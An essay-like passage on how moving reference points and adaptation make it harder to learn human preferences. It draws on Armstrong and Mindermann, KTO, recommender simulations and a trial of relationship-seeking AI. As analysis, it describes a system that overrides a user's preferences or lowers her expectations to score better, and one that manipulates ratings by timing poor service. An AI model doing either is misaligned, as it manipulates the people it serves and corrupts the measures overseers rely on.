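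They also argue, but have not proved, that any realistic explanation would be much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. Critics have replied that a long explanation could still be the shortest way to produce behaviour as complicated as ours. The critics add that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, a conclusion most scientists would be reluctant to accept. If the critics are right, the true explanation could be the shortest, but its advantage over the reversed version would be tiny.

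To decide between explanations of a person's behavior, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or an approximately rational way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. When a person's reference point moves, the observer also needs an assumption about whether adapting is a bias or part of what the person values.

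Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She might want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. An observer who could read the algorithm in her head could tell which she wanted, if they knew what each part referred to.

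*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a narrower problem, in which the observer already suspects a particular bias. People often learn more from good results than from bad ones. An observer who only watches can't distinguish a user with such a bias from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. The paper proposes deliberately changing the feedback to tell them apart.

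Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a user corrects her estimate of its value by 20 percent of the error after a success but only 10 percent after a failure. If a success is worth 1, her estimate settles around 0.67. An unbiased user who gets 1.33 from each success would reach the same estimate. If an experimenter raises the success rate to 80 percent, the biased user's estimate rises to about 0.89 and the unbiased user's to 1.07. An observer can then tell the two users apart, because there were only two explanations to consider. The experiment doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which allows any planner and applies even to an observer who already knows how the person would respond to every experiment.

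### Prospect theory as a training method

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, builds a reference point into the training of language models. It needs only a label that says whether each answer is good or bad, whereas the usual methods need people to compare answers. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since the start of this training. The value of a good answer is then:

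value = σ(β(r − z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and z is an estimate of the average r across the model's own answers. For a bad answer, the method uses z − r instead. Designers can give good and bad answers different weights, which works like loss aversion.

With β = 1, an answer with r = 2 has a value of 0.73 when z is 1 and 0.5 when z is 2. The reference point rises as the model moves away from its starting version, but it does not depend on what a particular rater is used to. Suppose the woman on the meal plan labels a week "good" if she would rate it above 6. She would label meals of quality 6 "good" after a poor week and "bad" after a good one, and KTO could not account for the difference.

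Later methods changed the reference point without solving this problem. Binary Classifier Optimization, also from 2024, used as its reference point an average of the rewards that the model implicitly assigns to good and bad answers. *Humanline*, a 2025 paper from some of the researchers behind KTO, used another part of prospect theory, the way people misjudge probabilities, to explain why models often learn better from freshly generated answers. Neither method records a rater's earlier experiences, which a system would need to estimate b.

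### Systems that change what people want

A recommender system may change people's tastes and then learn preferences that it helped to create. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) simulates this with three psychological effects. The simulation represents each user's tastes and each item as a list of numbers, and the user's rating of an item depends on how well the two lists match.

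In their model of *mere exposure*, people come to like what they see often. Each recommendation moves the user's tastes a fraction γ of the remaining way towards the item. At γ = 0.1, seeing the same item 20 times moves the user's tastes 88 percent of the way towards it. If the item is a sports programme and the user used to dislike sports, a system could then correctly report that she likes sports.

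In their model of operant conditioning, a user's tastes move towards items that are better than expected and away from those that are worse. The expectation is a weighted average of past ratings, so the reference point moves. (The paper's formula for surprise has the opposite sign from its explanation.) Their model of hedonic adaptation has a fixed baseline, and the user's tastes drift back to it whatever the system recommends.

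The operant conditioning model predicts cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. If the system always recommends the predicted favourite, the user likes it more and more until her expectations catch up. After a small disappointment, she starts to lose interest, until almost nothing interests her. Her expectations then fall until something pleases her again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they didn't test any of the models on real users.

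They also simulated a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than a standard recommender. When tastes changed through mere exposure, it achieved higher ratings and more variety, because it kept the user's tastes moving. A company that checked only those two measures would think the service had improved.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why a system might override a person's preferences even if its goal is to satisfy them. Suppose it assigns 99 percent probability to one account of what she values, and would score 10 by that standard if it left her preferences alone. It could instead give her a new preference that is very easy to satisfy. This would score 100 if the new preference is the right standard, and 9.5 if the original is. The expected value of overriding her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, so a system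 that maximizes expected value would do it. Such a system could benefit from lowering her expectations, because someone who expects little is easy to please.

### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

A randomized trial shows how far early and later judgements can differ. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the versions more or less *relationship-seeking* by adjusting the model's internal activity. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in a bond with the user, while the *relationship-avoiding* versions were cold and formal.

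| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | Fell by 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking AI, with no clear change for the other |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose for both, but faster with relationship-seeking AI |
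| Helpfulness | +0.2 points, not significant | No clear change |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Compared at the end, allowing for starting levels |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Compared at the end, allowing for starting levels |

(The points are on scales from 0 to 100.)

People's enjoyment faded while their attachment persisted. At the end of the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking AI were also 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "liking" separating from "wanting", as happens in some addictions. They classed 23 percent of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 23 people.

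The pattern resembles an opponent process, in which repetition weakens a pleasure and strengthens the distress when it ends. But sadness rose mostly in the last week, so participants may have been reacting to the approaching end of the study, when they would lose daily access. A stronger test would track people's moods for some weeks afterwards to see whether those who had used the warmer AI felt worse than those who hadn't.

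The results are a clearer warning about training on first impressions. RLHF usually relies on judgements of single interactions, and the advantage in engagement was almost three times as large in the first session as it was later. But the order didn't reverse within the month. At the same rate, the gap would have taken about 11 more sessions to close, or longer if adaptation slowed, as it often does. The most appealing versions were only moderately relationship-seeking, so a system trained on first impressions wouldn't necessarily become as warm as possible.

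Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that providers should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode in which the model is optimized for users' long-term well-being. Developers would use signals such as whether people later regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users could choose between a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them, and they could overrule the model's advice.

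Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another perspective. This is the least demanding of their training signals. Developers could also train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome. The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations by their later results, which requires following people over time. Anderson and colleagues accept that this could threaten privacy, and argue that follow-up should be voluntary and minimal.

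The trial suggests that the signal may also be very weak. After a month in which participants had roughly 20 conversations each, the estimated effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. A developer would have learned almost nothing from that measure about which version to prefer. Waiting longer doesn't remove the reference point either. If the developers of the meal plan surveyed people only at the end of the month, they would still reward three poor weeks followed by a good one.

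### Which satisfaction should count?

Even a perfect model of someone's reference point doesn't determine what an assistant should aim for. Suppose the assistant can provide one of three things. The invented numbers below show how much each would improve a person's initial satisfaction, her satisfaction once she is used to it, and her health.

| Option | Satisfaction at first | Satisfaction after adaptation | Health |
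|---|---|---|---|
| A better phone | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relief from chronic pain | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Safe water for someone used to unsafe water | 1 | 0 | 5 |

An assistant would choose the phone if its goal were her present satisfaction, pain relief if its goal were her satisfaction after adaptation, and the water if its goal were her health.

People can report their present satisfaction themselves, without an expert deciding what is good for them. But this measure favours novelty, and a system can increase it by lowering expectations first. Satisfaction after adaptation avoids both problems, and it supports the economists who think people sacrifice too much for pay. However, it gives no weight to anything people get used to, good or bad. If the woman would eventually adapt to losing her safe water, the loss would not matter in the long run by this standard.

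Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objects to the fox's change of preference because the fox neither chose nor noticed it, but he allows that a person who deliberately learns to want what she can have may be acting wisely. By this standard, a system that lowered someone's expectations without her noticing would be doing something wrong even if she ended up content.

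The economist Amartya Sen argues that satisfaction can hide serious deprivation, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time learn to take pleasure in small things. He cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought widows were generally more deprived than widowers. The widows may have come to regard poor health as normal, although they may also have been less willing to complain to an interviewer.

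Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), proposes a standard that doesn't depend on satisfaction. She lists central *capabilities* that a society should secure for everyone, such as being able to have good health and take part in political life. Capabilities are opportunities, so people can decline to use them. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well nourished.

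This approach is dangerous because it lets an observer dismiss any contentment they find hard to believe. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that people do this when disabled people say their lives are good. The panel studies of disability don't settle her objection, because a lasting fall in average satisfaction can't show that a particular person who reports a good life is mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a system built to serve someone's preferences has a reason to take control away from her if it judges her irrational.

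An assistant could treat a person's capabilities as a limit on what it does and leave other decisions to her. It would not reduce her opportunities or deliberately lower her expectations, even if this made her more satisfied, but within those limits it would help with what she chose. It could also tell her when she was likely to get used to something, so she could decide how much that mattered. This wouldn't fully solve the problem of adaptive preferences. Someone who has learned to expect little might never ask for safe water, so the assistant would have to raise it first.

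### Modelling adaptation without sharing it

An assistant whose reward follows a fixed rule can still learn what people want when their reference points move. It doesn't need a moving reference point of its own, because it can treat a person's reference point as a fact about the world, like her blood pressure, and predict how each option will change it.

Sharing the user's adaptation could make an assistant worse. Suppose its reward depends on the user's comfort, and arranging treatment for the user's chronic pain would take some effort. An assistant with a fixed reward might arrange the treatment when one whose reward had adapted to the user's pain would not, because adaptation shrinks the value of lasting relief but not the effort needed to arrange it.

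The best argument for giving a learner a moving reference point like ours is that being like people might make them easier to understand. People often predict how others will feel by imagining themselves in the same position. If human values grow out of innate drives, as shard theory claims, a learner without those drives might also misunderstand people in ways that nobody thought to test. But having a moving reference point doesn't guarantee an accurate model of one. Impact bias and projection bias show that people predict adaptation poorly despite experiencing it all their lives.

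Developers can't assume that language models have learned to predict people's feelings accurately from human writing. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested rated gains too intensely relative to losses. An assistant with that error would overestimate how much a bonus would please someone compared with how much an equal pay cut would hurt. To test how well a model predicts adaptation, researchers could give it the first few years of people's answers from a panel study it hadn't seen and ask it to predict the rest.

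An accurate model of a person's reference point can also be used to manipulate that person. A meal service that could predict how quickly a customer's expectations fall could work out how many weeks of poor meals to serve before a good week to raise the final rating. Developers could detect this by recording meal quality separately from the ratings, because the final rating would go up while average meal quality fell.
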